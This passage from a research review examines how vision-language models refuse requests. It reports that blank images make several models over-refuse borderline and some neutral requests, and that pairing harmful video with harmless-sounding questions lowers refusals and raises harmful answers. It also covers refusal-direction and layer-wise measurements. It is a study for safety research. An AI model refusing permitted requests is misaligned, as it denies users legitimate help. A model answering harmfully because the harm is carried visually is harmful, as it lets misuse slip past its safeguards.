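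These results partly fit Xu and colleagues' idea that refusals depend on a region of hidden states that text reaches and images often miss. Newer models have a small set of mid-layer neurons that matter for refusing both text and pictures. But they also refuse many harmful pictures, and they still refuse most of them without those neurons. A single text-aligned safety region would explain LLaVA's failures better than it explains the refusals of Qwen3.5 or Gemma 4.

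### When a blank image makes a model more cautious

An image can also make newer models refuse requests they should answer. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the same harmless requests with and without a blank image, including borderline questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Refusals of neutral requests (%), without → with blank image | Refusals of borderline requests (%), without → with blank image |
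|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 |

When the same blank image was attached to every request, three of the four models refused far more of the borderline ones, but only one became noticeably more cautious about neutral ones.

The first sample of borderline requests covered only deception and harassment, because the researchers had taken the first entries in a file sorted by category. They repeated the test with 300 requests from all ten categories of the benchmark and report that the first sample had understated the effect.

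These are closed models, so a separate filter around the model could be causing the refusals. But Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that the researchers ran without any filter, showed increases of 28 to 32 points in three runs. Three other open models didn't show the effect, so it isn't common to all vision-language models.

Longer inputs don't explain the effect in Qwen3-VL-8B either. Without an image, the model refused 54 percent of the requests in this test. Adding neutral text with as many tokens as the largest blank image left the rate at 54 percent, while adding that image raised it to 86 percent.

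The blank image also reduced attack success on harmful requests from the same benchmark by 5 to 18 points. A blank image can't help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so it seems to lower the threshold for refusing.

In LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, Zou and colleagues found that a blank image moved harmful requests towards the safe side. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found signs of the opposite shift in newer models. They compared a refusal direction computed from text with the hidden states of safe and unsafe images in Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma3-4B and InternVL3.5-8B. In Gemma3, the hidden states of both kinds of image leaned strongly towards refusal. The direction hardly separated safe from unsafe images in any of the three models.

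This lean doesn't by itself make the models refuse. When asked for captions, they described more than 99 percent of the safe images, and Gemma3 refused only 18.2 percent of the unsafe ones. A high reading on the refusal direction can therefore come from a component that almost every image adds and that has little effect on the answer.

D'Incà and colleagues removed this common component by subtracting the average hidden state of randomly coloured images. The measured separation between safe and unsafe images then rose in all three models, but some of the increase comes from using cosine similarity. Suppose the hidden states of an unsafe and a safe image both have length 100, and their projections on the refusal direction are 12 and 10. Their cosines are then 0.12 and 0.10. If subtracting the common component lowers both projections by 9 and both lengths to 20, the cosines become 0.15 and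 0.05. The difference between the cosines is now five times as large, although the projections are still 2 apart.

The low separation in the original hidden states therefore doesn't show that the models miss the harm in images. This is supported by the results of the researchers' defence, which pushes an image input further towards refusal only if the corrected reading is already positive. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the defence raised refusals of unsafe images from 14.2 to 78.5 percent, while refusals of safe images rose only from 0.1 to 2.2 percent. One direction learned from text was enough to distinguish most of the harmful images, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that visual safety needs at least 50 directions.

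Without the correction for the common component, the same defence made another recent model, Molmo2-8B, refuse 99.2 percent of safe images. Methods that compare images with a direction learned from text can fail badly without this correction.

### Harmful video and harmful text

Video is another test of whether models recognise visual harm but fail to refuse. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied six open models that accept video, using 5,020 clips. Each harmful clip was paired with an openly harmful question or a harmless-sounding one on the same topic.

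When asked openly harmful questions, the models refused 53.05 percent of the time on average, and 35.84 percent of their answers were harmful. When the questions sounded harmless, refusals fell to 14.22 percent and harmful answers rose to 48.33 percent. MiniCPM-V-4.5 was an exception, giving harmful answers more often when the questions were openly harmful.

Poor recognition doesn't seem to be the main cause of the failures. When the researchers asked the models to describe 300 of the clips, 89.94 percent of the descriptions at least partly matched the harmful intent. The models were also 91 percent accurate on basic facts such as the setting and the number of people, but that result is less relevant. A model that identifies harm when asked to describe a clip may still not do so when asked for something else. Comparing descriptions and answers clip by clip would show how many harmful answers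 involved clips whose harmful intent the model had recognized.

The researchers then computed a refusal direction from separate text and image data and projected the hidden state of the last text token onto it. A higher projection score means closer alignment with refusal. The scale differs between models, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Harmful video, harmless-sounding text | Harmful text alone | Harmful video, harmful text | Harmless-sounding text alone |
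|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.13 | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −0.16 | 3.69 | 30.15 | −19.29 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 20.70 | 30.88 | 27.27 | 18.17 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10.79 | 41.97 | 49.25 | −8.13 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 9.72 | 23.94 | 16.95 | 4.16 |

In all six models, harmful footage with harmless-sounding text aligns with refusal more weakly than harmful text alone. This is the clearest evidence that the imbalance between text and visual input persists beyond LLaVA. In four of the models, adding the footage to harmless-sounding text raises alignment with refusal. Testing harmless videos with the same questions would show whether the harmful content or merely the presence of a video causes that rise.

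Within one condition, higher scores usually went with more refusals, but comparing scores across conditions can be misleading. Adding harmful footage to harmful text raised InternVL3.5's score from 3.69 to 30.15, yet its refusal rate fell from 82.7 to 53.1 percent. The video may add a common component to the score, as still images do in D'Incà and colleagues' models.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to consider the visual evidence before deciding whether to answer. The rate of harmful answers to the harmless-sounding questions fell to an average of 0.80 percent. The models can evidently use what they see to avoid harmful answers, but the test included only harmful videos, so the prompt may have made them more cautious about all videos. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly gave safe answers instead of refusing, so indiscriminate refusal can't explain its improvement.

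### Where refusal is strongest in newer models

No published study appears to have measured Jiang and colleagues' refusal-token curve with harmful images on an open model released in 2026, so it is unknown whether the rise and decline they found also occurs in the newest models. Several related layer-by-layer measurements don't suggest that refusal generally fades before the output.

The closest evidence comes from Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B and Phi-3-Vision harmless questions about images and told the models to decline if the answer was uncertain or not visible. For each layer, they computed a refusal direction from declined and answered questions, then measured how far the instruction moved the hidden states along that direction.

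In Qwen3-VL-8B, questions the model declined moved increasingly towards refusal from the middle layers onwards, while those it answered stayed closer to their original path. LLaVA showed a similar but weaker pattern, and in Phi-3-Vision the two groups largely overlapped. Jiang and colleagues found the late decline in LLaVA, so a refusal reading can evidently develop differently in the same model, depending on the inputs and the measure.

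But the study tests refusals for lack of information, in which the model says an object isn't visible. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that such refusals have different directions from safety refusals. The measure may also favour late layers, because Gupta and Chakraborty didn't divide the projection by the length of the hidden state, which can grow with depth.

They also removed the refusal direction from one layer at a time and found that late layers had the largest effect on how often the models declined. This is causal evidence that late layers matter, but the size of each change equalled the distance between the two groups at that layer, so the late interventions were also stronger if the groups lie further apart in late layers.

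D'Incà and colleagues got the most refusals of unsafe images from the same Qwen3-VL-8B by strengthening the refusal direction at layer 16, well before the end of the network. A refusal could begin in the middle layers and still be reversible near the output, so this result is compatible with the late effect. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that the best layers depend on the intervention. In Qwen3-VL-4B, pushing activations along a direction worked well in selected early vision layers, while scaling them worked better in selected later ones.

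For each model, V-DEAL selected the four layers whose refusal direction best separated refusals from other responses. These were layers 24 to 27 in Qwen2-VL-7B, at or next to the end of a 28-layer network, and layers 23 to 26 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In InternVL3.5-8B and InternVideo2.5-8B they were layers 20 to 23, close to where the separation peaks in LLaVA. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* found that the refusal direction in Qwen3-VL-32B was strongest in late layers.

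Models that reason before they answer need to be measured at more than one token. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) tested six reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and found that harm stayed readable throughout the reasoning, while the MLPs added most of the evidence for refusal only when the answer began. It also found that harm was readable before safety training, which mainly strengthened the step from recognizing harm to refusing.

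None of these methods can show whether the pattern holds in closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, because only their developers can read the hidden states. The blank-image tests show that an attachment changes these models' answers, but not what happens inside the models.
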